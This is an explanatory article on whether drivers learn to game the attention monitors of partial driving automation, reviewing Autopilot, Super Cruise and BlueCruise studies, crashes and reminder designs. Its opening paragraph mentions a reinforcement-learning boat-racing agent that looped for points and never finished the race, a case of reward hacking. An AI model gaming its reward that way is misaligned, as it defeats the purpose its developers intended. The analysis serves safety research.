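Drivers differ from an AI system trained on a flawed reward, which is where many AI researchers encounter Goodhart's law. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system towards whatever scores higher. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race. Only the score shaped the agent's behaviour during training. A driver already has aims of her own, including getting home alive, which keep her watching the road to some extent whatever the sensor measures.

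The driver also has no reason to push the measure to its limit. The boat gained points from every extra target, but a driver gains nothing from a second tug once the icon has gone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how often the measure differs enormously from the true goal, because hard optimisation selects those rare cases. A driver who stops as soon as the icon disappears isn't optimising that hard. She can also understand what the check is for and hold the wheel for that reason, as the typical Model 3 driver apparently did for most of the month.

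## Do drivers adapt to cameras that watch their eyes?

A driver can tug the steering wheel while reading a message, but to satisfy a camera that follows her eyes, she has to stop reading and look at the road for at least a moment. Gaze is therefore a closer proxy for attention than wheel movement, though she could still learn how short a glance is enough.

### How a gaze timer works

Software estimates from the camera image where the driver's head or eyes are pointing. When they turn away from the road, a timer starts, and the car issues a reminder if the timer reaches its limit. In the simplest design, looking back at the road ends the reminder and resets the timer.

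Super Cruise first reminds the driver by flashing a green light bar on the steering wheel. If she doesn't look up, the bar flashes red and she has to take over the steering. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* describes a message to keep her eyes on the road, along with a vibrating seat or chimes. If she still doesn't respond, she loses Super Cruise for the rest of the trip, and eventually the car stops in its lane.

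It is hard to decide how long drivers should be able to look away before the camera system alerts them. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on in-car displays advise against designs that take drivers' eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time, because longer glances raise the risk of a crash. A gaze timer set to two seconds would go off constantly, but a longer one would allow glances long enough to raise that risk.

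Suppose a system reminds drivers after they look away from the road for five seconds, and a half-second look back resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looks down for 4.5 seconds and up for half a second would never get a reminder, yet she would watch the road only 10% of the time. At 70 miles per hour, she would travel about 460 feet during each look down. These numbers are invented, and a real system may require a longer look before it resets, but they illustrate minimal compliance with a simple gaze timer.

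Goodhart's law would affect gaze timers differently from torque sensors. A tug on the wheel has almost no safety value, while even half a second of looking ahead may be enough to notice brake lights. So a driver who looks up only to reset a gaze timer should be better informed than one who tugs the wheel only to satisfy a torque sensor. But looking up interrupts whatever she is reading more than a tug does, so she has more reason to keep the glance short.

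Learning is also harder to detect when the system tracks gaze. Drivers who use a phone or a map look up every few seconds anyway for safety, and this habit can keep the timer from running out even if they have never noticed it. To show that drivers adapt to the timer, researchers would need to find that the pattern changes with experience, for example that looks away come to last just under the limit, or that looks at the road get shorter.

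### Glances that reset the timer

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people, according to the Associated Press article *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026). BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera, but NTSB investigators found that it did not effectively counter distraction because brief glances at the road reset its gaze timer.

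In the San Antonio, Texas, crash, the driver was searching for navigation information on the car's screen. He repeatedly looked away from the road and hardly looked at it in between. NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the car just before either crash. The investigators concluded that a series of short glances away can be dangerous, and that a monitor needs to evaluate the pattern of glances over a longer period.

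This driver's behaviour matches the invented example fairly well, but it doesn't show that he had learned anything about the timer. Someone looking for a destination on a map glances up and down in much the same way in a car with no monitoring. If the timer didn't work against ordinary distraction, drivers had little need to game it.

The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired and had been using a phone, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. The monitoring had a different weakness in this case. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* reports that it could not tell a driver paying attention to the road from one looking at a screen. A driver looking at a screen can therefore pass the check without looking up.

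### Reminders after two seconds, seven seconds or never

The best experiment on how gaze reminders affect supervision is Vasquez (2015), *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers' Trust*, which analysed data from 56 people who drove a prototype partially automated car on a test track for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter in the car handed them cards with email, navigation and web-browsing tasks to do on a tablet. One group got a reminder after two consecutive seconds of inattention, another after seven, and a third never got one.

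The reminder began as a yellow light. If the driver kept looking away, it changed to a red light with a vibration, and then to a red light, vibration and sound that lasted until the driver took the wheel. Nobody told the drivers how the system worked. In one session, with the attention reminders switched off and no lane warning, the experimenter secretly made the car drift out of its lane over about three seconds.

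| | Reminder after 2 seconds | Reminder after 7 seconds | No reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 18 | 21 | 17 |
| Reminders per hour | 223 | 64 | 0 |
| Looked up during the drift | 44% | 80% | 41% |
| Took the wheel | 44% | 70% | 35% |
| Car left its lane | 88% | 85% | 100% |

Drivers in Vasquez's seven-second group were about twice as likely to look up as drivers who got no reminders (80% against 41%). Vasquez reports that they were five times more likely to react, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 24.6, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The differences in taking the wheel and in leaving the lane could have been due to chance.

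Before the drift, drivers in the two-second group had received an average of 76 reminders, compared with 20 in the seven-second group, yet they did barely better than people who had received none. Vasquez suggests that they had either stopped responding to the reminders or come to rely on them. The second possibility closely resembles what the Model 3 drivers did with Autopilot's icon. Drivers who looked up only when the yellow light appeared would have lost their cue when the experimenter switched the reminders off.

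There is also some evidence for the other possibility. In the parent study, reported in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), drivers looked up at the yellow light early on, but some later waited for the red light and the vibration. A few ignored even the final stage to finish a task. The Autopilot drivers, by contrast, let fewer reminders escalate as the month went on. The track car had no lockout, so drivers who waited faced no penalty beyond the annoyance of the alerts. About 44% of the reminders on the track were also false alarms, which gives people a good reason to stop responding.

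The drivers adapted within three hours. It's less clear that they would do the same on a real road, since the experimenters had asked them to use the tablet and were sitting in the car with them. One participant said the experimenter wouldn't have got into a car that wasn't reasonably safe. The difference between the two-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, so the idea that frequent reminders work worse is only a plausible hypothesis.

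### Super Cruise owners

Data from ordinary owners cover far more driving but contain much less detail. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, collected records wirelessly from 2,642 Cadillac CT6 sedans between February 2020 and April 2021. Owners drove 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on, in about 304,000 stretches with a median length of 2.6 minutes. Their later study, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, covered 5,829 cars from the 2021 model year and 2.8 million miles. GM staff worked on both studies.

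Drivers got at least one attention reminder in 47% of the stretches in the first study and 49% in the second. (The first study's abstract gives 57%, but this is probably a slip, because the paper gives the same figure for stretches in which drivers overrode the steering.) In the first study, drivers resolved 91% of reminders at the first stage, compared with 90% in the second study.

LeBlanc and colleagues don't report reminders per mile, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for the first study. The car asked the driver to take over once every 8.8 minutes of Super Cruise driving, or about 174,000 times in all, and 24% of the requests they could classify followed an attention reminder. If those requests came from the 9% of reminders that drivers didn't resolve, there were about 460,000 reminders in all, or roughly 270 per 1,000 miles. Autopilot's rate in the first week of the Model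 3 study was 262.

So the gaze monitor seems to have issued first reminders about as often as the torque sensor did. But by the same estimate, Super Cruise drivers got about 24 escalated reminders per 1,000 miles, while the Model 3 drivers got about six. Super Cruise may have allowed less time before escalating. A flashing bar on the wheel may also be easy to miss when the driver is looking down, and if the camera has lost track of the driver's face, looking ahead may not clear the reminder. The records contain no video, so we can't tell which of these explanations apply or which reminders were false alarms.

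Lockouts occurred in 32% of the cars in the first study whose drivers ever used Super Cruise. In the second study, 2.1% of about 249,000 takeover requests ended in a lockout, or roughly one every 540 miles. But drivers can be locked out for failing to answer any takeover request, including one that comes when lane markings disappear, so not all lockouts are failures of attention.

None of this shows whether owners changed with experience. LeBlanc and colleagues averaged over whole fleets and didn't know who was driving. The near-identical figures in the two studies are little evidence about learning, since the cars and owners were different. When recording began, most owners in the first study were probably past their first few weeks with the system, the period when the Model 3 drivers changed most.

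A smaller study did film the drivers, 14 people from the Boston area who each drove a CT6 with Super Cruise for a month in 2018 or 2019. It was part of the MIT programme that later lent out the Model 3s. The researchers examined 187 times when Super Cruise abruptly prompted the driver to take over, mostly in good weather and daylight. In the 10 seconds before these prompts, drivers had their hands off the wheel 78% of the time, which Super Cruise allows, and their eyes on the road about 80% of the time.

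After the request, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell to 69%, while the share spent looking at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%. Drivers took about six seconds to begin looking back at the road. Autopilot's silent icon also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The study doesn't show whether drivers learned how long they could look away, because the researchers chose occasions when Super Cruise had reached a limit, not when the driver had looked away for too long, and they analysed the month as a whole.

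### Responding quickly for 14 months

Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, followed drivers for much longer than any other study of these reminders. Their 27 participants, aged 21 to 75, drove with a pre-production system for 14 months and covered 354,768 miles with it switched on, about 13,000 each. The monitoring system, presumably a camera like the one in Super Cruise, issued escalating reminders. Drivers usually complied and responded quickly, and there was no evidence that their responses faded with repeated reminders.

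This is good evidence against the worry that drivers come to ignore reminders. Glaser works for GM, which has a stake in the result, so the same finding from an independent team would be more convincing. The trips also averaged 60 miles, so the participants may not be typical commuters.

Prompt responses to reminders aren't evidence against gaming, because a driver who games a reminder also responds to it promptly. The Model 3 drivers would have done very well in a habituation study, even though they were letting go of the wheel sooner after each reminder. The equivalent measure for gaze would be how soon a driver looks away again after looking back at the road to stop a reminder, and whether that interval shrinks over the months.

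No published study seems to have followed the same drivers on real roads from their first week with a gaze monitor and reported, week by week, where they looked before, during and after its reminders. The simulated city commute by Nkusi and colleagues comes closest. Single glances away seemed to get a little longer over its five drives. We would expect this from drivers who were learning the monitor's limit, but the change was small and the drivers were in no real danger.

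Many drivers will at least put up with being watched. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that can monitor the driver even when no automation is in use, and 87% said they had it on for most or all of their drives. That is encouraging, because a monitor does nothing when it is switched off, but a survey can't show how drivers behave when the camera reminds them.

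### What Tesla's camera checks in 2026

Teslas now monitor the driver with the cabin camera as well as through the steering wheel. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the car tracks the driver's eyes, head movement and steering input. Tesla has therefore changed this safeguard since the month-long Autopilot study, partly through a recall in 2023.

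Tesla has said that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Tesla now sells FSD as FSD Supervised. Osmonbekov reported in late November 2026 that it still requires a driver to monitor the road (*Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026).

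Many owners say the car lets them keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. If so, the reminders are less strict than the manual.

It is harder to establish whether Tesla also loosened its reminders for drivers using phones. In December 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on X that the latest version of the software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. He didn't say how long a driver may look down or how that limit had changed. If the car does wait longer when traffic is light, Tesla has itself widened the gap between satisfying the car's monitoring and paying attention, before any driver has learned to exploit it.

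In a letter to Tesla, the US regulator NHTSA pointed out that the owner's manuals require hands on the wheel and constant attention. It asked whether Tesla stood by that position and how the company reconciled it with "conflicting public statements". In the same letter, NHTSA worried that a feature offering FSD to drivers whom the car presumes to be drowsy would encourage people to use the system when they were unfit to supervise it.

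That feature came up again in September 2026, when Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary, who oversees NHTSA. He was responding to an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) quotes a message Tesla reportedly introduced in a software update, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". He argued that suggesting FSD to a drowsy driver is quite different from suggesting it to an alert one who has briefly drifted in the lane.

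He asked for written answers to five questions by 30 September:

- whether NHTSA knew of the videos, and whether it had assessed them as a sign of a systemic problem with Tesla's monitoring
- what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers sleep, watch video or otherwise stop supervising
- what data NHTSA had on inattention and drowsiness in crashes involving Autopilot or FSD since January 2024
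- how well it thought the cabin camera worked, including when something interferes with its view
- what findings would lead it to treat the monitoring as a safety defect, which could mean a recall

The videos show that some people sleep in moving Teslas, and some drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the camera. Neither source shows how common these behaviors are, so the question about data is probably the most useful. People post what is striking, and NHTSA's current investigation of FSD covers 3.2 million cars, so the problem could be rare or common given only 43 clips. The 17 clips posted in 2026 may reflect more cars on the road with FSD, or more interest in such clips. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC that as it had improved, "the taboo has fallen away". His account fits the evidence on trust in reliable automation, but it comes from only one driver.

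The clips also provide little evidence about learning. Drivers who evade the camera are cheating deliberately, and a sleeping driver whom the camera misses hasn't gamed anything. Glancing at the road every few seconds between messages would resemble the Autopilot findings, but people are unlikely to post such dull footage.

European regulators may know more. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 after an 18-month assessment, and five other EU countries accepted its certificate. Drivers there must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. But according to Popa, the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't check how the authority tested the monitoring.

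### Looking without taking it in

A driver who glances up from a screen needs time to work out what the car and the traffic are doing. In the track experiment, 80% of the seven-second group looked up during the drift and 70% took the wheel, but the car still left its lane in 85% of cases. Three seconds was too short for most people to notice the drift and correct it. A timer that resets at the first glance counts the driver as attentive before she has had time to understand the scene.

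Looking at the road for longer doesn't ensure that a driver is paying attention, because her mind can wander while she faces forward. The camera can measure where her eyes point, but not whether she has noticed that the car ahead is braking or whether she expects her own car to respond. In one test-track experiment, some drivers crashed into an obstacle while looking at the road, and a gaze timer would not have reminded them.

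## Does minimal compliance cause crashes?

By the fourth week of the Autopilot study, drivers were setting off more reminders but letting fewer of them escalate. If short lapses had replaced long ones, the drivers may have become safer, because someone who looks up after three seconds has missed less than someone who looks up after 18. But if there were enough short lapses, the drivers may have become less safe. IIHS called the effect on safety "hard to measure". It noted that a crash becomes more likely the longer attention wanders, but also that lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

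### Looking away for two seconds

Most of the evidence on glances comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers use cameras in volunteers' cars to record their driving. Crashes are rare, so they also count near-crashes, in which someone avoids a collision with a sudden manoeuvre. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, compared these events with ordinary driving by the same pool of drivers. Glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Brief glances to check the surrounding traffic lowered it.

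The two seconds were the total for all glances in a six-second window, so a driver who looked away three times for 0.8 seconds each was over the limit. Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, later compared each driver with themselves in similar conditions, which removes differences between careful and careless people. The odds ratio for more than two seconds in six fell from 2.1 to 1.6, still well above the 1.0 that would mean no added risk. Looking away for three seconds in a 15-second window raised the odds by about 30%.

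*Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, National Academies, 2015) examined rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a later study of more than 3,000 drivers. Most of the crashes followed a glance of less than two seconds. Typically, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close and looked back too late. A long glance gives the car ahead more time to slow down, but a short one is enough for a crash if that car brakes hard. Any one short glance is unlikely to coincide with hard braking, but drivers make so many that short glances account for most of the crashes.

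The researchers also checked whether looking away more than three seconds before the crash added to the risk, and found no measurable effect beyond that of the last few seconds. So in these data, the risk from short glances seems to add up mainly because each one is another chance for something to happen while the driver isn't looking.

It's unclear how well this carries over to partial automation, because the people in these studies were driving the cars themselves. Adaptive cruise control brakes when the car ahead slows, which should remove much of the danger in a short glance. It may also keep a longer gap than many drivers would. According to the National Academies report, drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they were more than two seconds behind the car ahead when the last glance began. The remaining danger comes from hazards the automation can't handle, and these studies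 didn't measure how that danger grows with glance length.

### How much worse would a long lapse have to be?

Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders rose by 69 per 1,000 Autopilot miles and escalated alerts fell by 2.7. As a rough estimate, if every first reminder marks a short lapse and every escalated alert a long one, a long lapse would have to be more than about 26 times as dangerous as a short one (69 ÷ 2.7) for this change to have made drivers safer.

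In a simple model, the danger of a lapse depends on how much longer it lasts than the time the driver has to avoid a hazard. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to appear at any moment during a lapse, and the driver can avoid it if she looks up within, say, two seconds. A three-second lapse then leads to a crash only if the hazard appears in the first second, and an 18-second lapse only if it appears in the first 16 seconds, so the longer lapse is 16 times as dangerous in this model. These lengths are roughly the average durations of first reminders and escalated sequences in the study.

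| Time the driver has to avoid the hazard | Danger of an 18-second lapse compared with a 3-second one | Effect of the change on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8.5 times | Worse |
| 2 seconds | 16 times | Worse |
| 2.5 seconds | 31 times | Better |
| 3 seconds or more | Short lapses are harmless | Better |

Swapping a few long lapses for many short ones made things worse if most of the hazards the car can't handle leave the driver less than about 2.4 seconds to respond, and better if most leave more. A change of half a second in either direction is enough to reverse the conclusion, and nobody measured this time for the Autopilot drivers.

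The other inputs are uncertain too. The confidence interval for the fall in escalated alerts runs from about 1 to 3.5 per 1,000 miles, which puts the break-even point between roughly 20 and 71 short lapses. If we count only the reminders that went to drivers with both hands off the wheel, which rose by about 140 per 1,000 miles, the break-even point is about 52. An alert's length is also a poor measure of a lapse's length, because the lapse may have begun long before the icon appeared.

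Researchers would need to film drivers' eyes continuously to do this comparison properly, because it has to include the lapses that ended without a reminder. They would also need to know how often the automation meets something it can't handle, and how long drivers have to respond when it does. The model also assumes that a driver who looks up in time will see what is wrong and act on it.

### Drivers who watched themselves crash

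Researchers at Volvo Cars tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes behind another car, which then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers counted in the crash result, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

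*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) reviews video of the same 76 people. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, and a researcher beside him triggered a reminder whenever the driver looked away for too long or too often. Thirty of the drivers also had to hold the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The researchers had told all 76 drivers that the system had limits and that they might have to steer around an object in the lane.

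The object came into view 11 seconds away, but the car in front soon hid it until it was about three seconds away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. The drivers who had to hold the wheel didn't steer any earlier either. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked.

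Afterwards, 95% of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so having just hit or avoided the object may have influenced the drivers' answers. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

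These drivers had complied with the reminders, so they weren't gaming them. A reminder can therefore get a driver to do everything it measures without her realising that she has to act.

The proxies did give some indication of who would crash. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the half hour before the object appeared, in which about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road ahead. Drivers who responded slowly to attention reminders were also more likely to crash. How drivers supervised over that half hour was more informative than where they looked in the last two seconds, when nearly all of them were looking ahead.

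The experiment probably overstates how often this would happen on a road. There was no other traffic, the stationary "car" was a balloon, and some people may have assumed that a test vehicle with researchers on board wouldn't let them hit anything. All 76 were using automation, so we also don't know how many would have crashed if they had been driving themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers began to avoid hazards significantly later and came closer to a collision when they were supervising the automation than when they were driving themselves.

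Holding the wheel may matter more when the car itself steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that in the closed-track experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, drivers responded better to an unannounced drift out of the lane if the system had made them put their hands on the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road.

### The last 19 minutes of the Mountain View drive

The 2018 crash in Mountain View began with a steering error of this kind. The Model X was following another car at about 65 mph when Autopilot steered it into the paved wedge between the highway and a left-hand exit lane. The timeline below combines the preliminary findings in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018) with the final findings in Wagman's *Tesla crash* (2020).

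| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 min 55 s | Autopilot begins its last continuous stretch |
| More than 15 min | Two visual alerts and one audible alert ask the driver to put his hands on the wheel |
| Last 60 s | The sensor detects his hands three times, for 34 seconds in total |
| About 6 s | The car steers left; the sensor detects no hands from here on |
| About 4 s | The car ahead is no longer in the way, and the Tesla speeds up from 62 mph |
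| 0 s | The Tesla hits the barrier at 71 mph; the driver has neither braked nor steered |

The driver got no reminder in the last 15 minutes, so he met the car's standard for supervision. The sensor detected his hands for more than half of the final minute, and he may have held the wheel for longer. But the phone data showed that a game was open in the foreground during the trip.

A stricter timer would hardly have helped. After the crash, Tesla changed Autopilot to alert drivers at 90 mph when it hasn't detected their hands for 10 seconds, with longer waits at lower speeds, but this driver's last hands-off spell lasted only six seconds. The same update added faster alerts for when the car detects no hands and can't follow the lane lines properly, which is closer to what went wrong here. The Tesla lost track of the lane lines about five seconds before impact. If it had sounded an alert at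 once, and the driver had reacted as fast as the average driver in the Virginia Tech project, he would have had a hand on the wheel with about three seconds left, but he would still have had to work out what was happening.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists the ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor because it "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) quotes the full findings, which add that the timing of the alerts was insufficient to get a response that would have prevented the crash. The same article mentions a report that the driver had complained about Autopilot changing lanes unprompted on that stretch of road, which, if true, gave him good reason to watch it there.

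This doesn't show that he had learned how long the car would wait. The published timeline covers one trip, and a torque sensor can also register hands that come and go within a minute during ordinary one-handed driving. The record of an earlier fatal crash, in which a Model S hit a truck, looks more like minimal compliance. According to Automotive Fleet's *Driver in Tesla Autopilot Crash Ignored Vehicle Warnings*, the driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes and got seven visual reminders, while the car detected his hands for 25 seconds in all, or about 3.6 seconds per reminder. Even so, we can't tell from these figures whether he would have seen the truck with his hands on the wheel.

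### Crash rates and insurance claims

Cars with partial automation don't appear to have worse crash records than similar cars without it, as they might if disengaged drivers were causing many crashes. Their records aren't clearly better either.

IIHS (2024) summarises studies of insurance claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. On the BMWs and Minis, the same two features cut these claims by 13%, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but adding lane centering made no significant difference. The claims data don't include the type of road or whether the automation was on,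 so minor parking-lot crashes could hide an effect on highways.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tried to avoid this problem by using police reports from 17 states. She counted only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that partial automation might prevent, and separated highways from slow roads.

| Crash rate with partial automation, compared with crash avoidance features alone | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
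|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan Rogue, lane-departure crashes | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, lane-departure crashes | 11% lower (could be chance) | No significant difference |

Something other than ProPILOT Assist, either in the cars or their owners, must explain at least part of the difference in the first column. The Rogues with the system also crashed less on slow roads, where drivers seldom switch it on, and the gap there was larger. Headlights may be part of the explanation, since the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and the gap in lane-departure crashes on highways was much wider in the dark.

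IIHS hasn't changed its view since. In June 2026 Jessica Jermakian, who runs its vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). The institutes' methods can detect large benefits. For example, IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of 2015–23 Mazdas that linked the fullest bundle of crash avoidance features to 39% fewer claims for damage to others. Adding Driver Attention Alert, which is meant to detect tired or distracted drivers, made no difference to claims. This is only weak evidence against attention reminders, because the feature works only after about 20 minutes at 41 mph or more and may rarely have come on.

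The main evidence on the other side comes from the manufacturers. After investigators reported on a Model S that had hit a stopped fire truck, Tesla told Consumer Reports that its data showed Autopilot users were safer than people driving without assistance. But people mostly use Autopilot on highways, which are safer per mile anyway. Cicchino notes that interstates accounted for 26% of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes. Their crash rate per mile was therefore about a third of the rate on other roads, so a system that did nothing could look three times as safe if people used it only on interstates. Cicchino cites work by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

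The Super Cruise field study offers better evidence of a benefit because it compared driving in similar conditions. LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than when drivers were in control or using only adaptive cruise control. Super Cruise may keep the car out of situations that require hard braking, but drivers who haven't noticed a hazard don't brake hard either. A separate comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, which Cicchino also cites, found no meaningful difference in crash risk on limited-access highways.

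Any effect would be hard to see in national figures. Rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates made up 6% of all police-reported crashes in 2021, according to Cicchino, and drivers use the automation for only part of their highway miles. The crash rate can also stay the same if the automation prevents some crashes by keeping its distance but causes others by letting drivers' attention drift. None of these crash and claims studies recorded how drivers responded to reminders, so they can't show whether people who had learned to clear them crashed more often than people who hadn't.

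## Which reminder designs are harder to game?

Drivers in the Autopilot study could clear the icon by tugging the wheel, with almost no effort and as often as they liked. Designers have several ideas for making that habit less rewarding. Few researchers have tested them on drivers who had weeks to adapt, so much of the evidence is about how people respond at first.

### Earlier reminders and faster escalation

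The simplest change is to show the first reminder sooner. In the 30-second cycle worked out earlier, a driver who touched the wheel only when the icon appeared had a hand on it 6% of the time. With a 10-second delay, that would rise to only 16% (2.1 seconds out of 13.1), and she would see about 4,200 icons per 1,000 miles instead of 1,700.

Escalating faster once the icon has appeared would do even less to curb this habit. The Model 3 drivers cleared the first reminder in about three seconds on average, and 98% of their alerts ended before the first tone. An earlier tone would mainly help drivers who miss the icon because they have been looking elsewhere for a long time. Those drivers may be more dangerous, but they aren't gaming the check.

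IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) grade reminders mostly on speed.

| Rating for attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within | Third kind of alert, or start of a slowdown, within |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Acceptable | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Marginal | 15 seconds | Later than 30 seconds, or never |
| Poor | Later than 15 seconds, or never | Not considered |

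A car could show a silent icon at five seconds, add a chime at 10 seconds and still get the top grade. Its drivers would still have the silent cue that the Model 3 drivers relied on. Sounding the chime from the start would remove that cue, but it would also make every false alarm audible.

Earlier isn't always better, either. In Vasquez's track experiment, reminders after two seconds seemed to help less than reminders after seven.

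### Intervals that change

Randomizing the timing of reminders is meant to stop drivers from learning when to expect the next one, but this is the kind of learning with the weakest evidence. It doesn't stop a driver who waits for the icon before responding, as the Model 3 drivers did.

Basing the reminder delay on the driver's record would discourage the habit directly. For example, a car could wait 30 seconds before the first reminder and halve the delay each time the driver needs another one within 10 minutes. The delays would be 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 seconds, and by the fourth it would be less trouble to hold the wheel. Nobody seems to have published a road test of this design. It would also need a better sensor than Autopilot had. In the last week of the study, 43% of first reminders went to drivers with a hand on the wheel, and the car would shorten the delay for them too.

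Cars can also adapt to the road. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested a more radical form of adaptation in a desktop simulator with 91 university students. In their backup conditions, the participant drove, and the automation took over only when eye tracking indicated that the driver was distracted. One version took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, and another did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Everyone had to play a number-memory game on a laptop while driving.

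Adding road context reduced unnecessary takeovers without making driving less safe. People disliked the version that judged attention only by their eyes, but they were as satisfied with the context version as others were with ordinary automated driving. This suggests that drivers object more to interventions that seem pointless than to being monitored.

When automation serves only as a backup, the driver has to keep driving and has no reminder to clear, so there is nothing to game in the usual sense. In half of the backup conditions, Cabrall and colleagues also hid any sign that the backup was active, so that people wouldn't rely on it. However, each drive lasted under three minutes, and participants in those conditions believed they were driving an ordinary car. Owners would read about the feature in the manual or discover it the first time it steered for them, and some might then rely on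 it. A backup also lacks the convenience that people pay for.

### Penalties that last

For a good grade on emergency procedures, IIHS requires the car to start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. Drivers can clear the lockout by turning the car off and on again at the next exit. Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot added a one-week suspension for repeat offenders that restarting the car doesn't clear.

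Lockouts fell during the Autopilot study, but this is only weak evidence that they deter people. A driver who tugs the wheel as soon as the icon appears avoids the penalty at the end of the sequence, and a harsher penalty, if anything, gives her more reason to keep doing that.

Under Tesla's suspension rule, a driver can get a strike for letting an alert escalate or for "receiving frequent warnings for inattention", according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The second condition gives drivers a reason to avoid even the first reminder, which had almost no consequences before. A driver who clears every icon in three seconds could still lose Autopilot for a week if she needed too many of them. NHTSA doesn't say how many warnings count as frequent, and it notes that a strike may depend on other factors.

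Such penalties sometimes fall on the wrong people, as may have happened to the Model 3 drivers who had a hand on the wheel when the alerts began. Losing lane centering for the rest of the trip also doesn't make a tired driver less tired.

### Watching hands and eyes together

A car that monitors both the driver's hands and eyes can catch a driver who tugs the wheel while reading a message, as well as one who watches the road while holding a phone in both hands.

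IIHS runs one of the few tests aimed specifically at deliberate cheating. Its engineers cover the camera with black foil and drape cheesecloth over the driver's cap and face. To test hand detection, they strap an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the steering wheel while the driver holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. The car has to issue an alert within 15 seconds, so a system that registers the weight as a hand fails.

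None of the 14 systems in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* has a good rating for driver monitoring. Ford's two systems rate as acceptable, four others are marginal and eight are poor.

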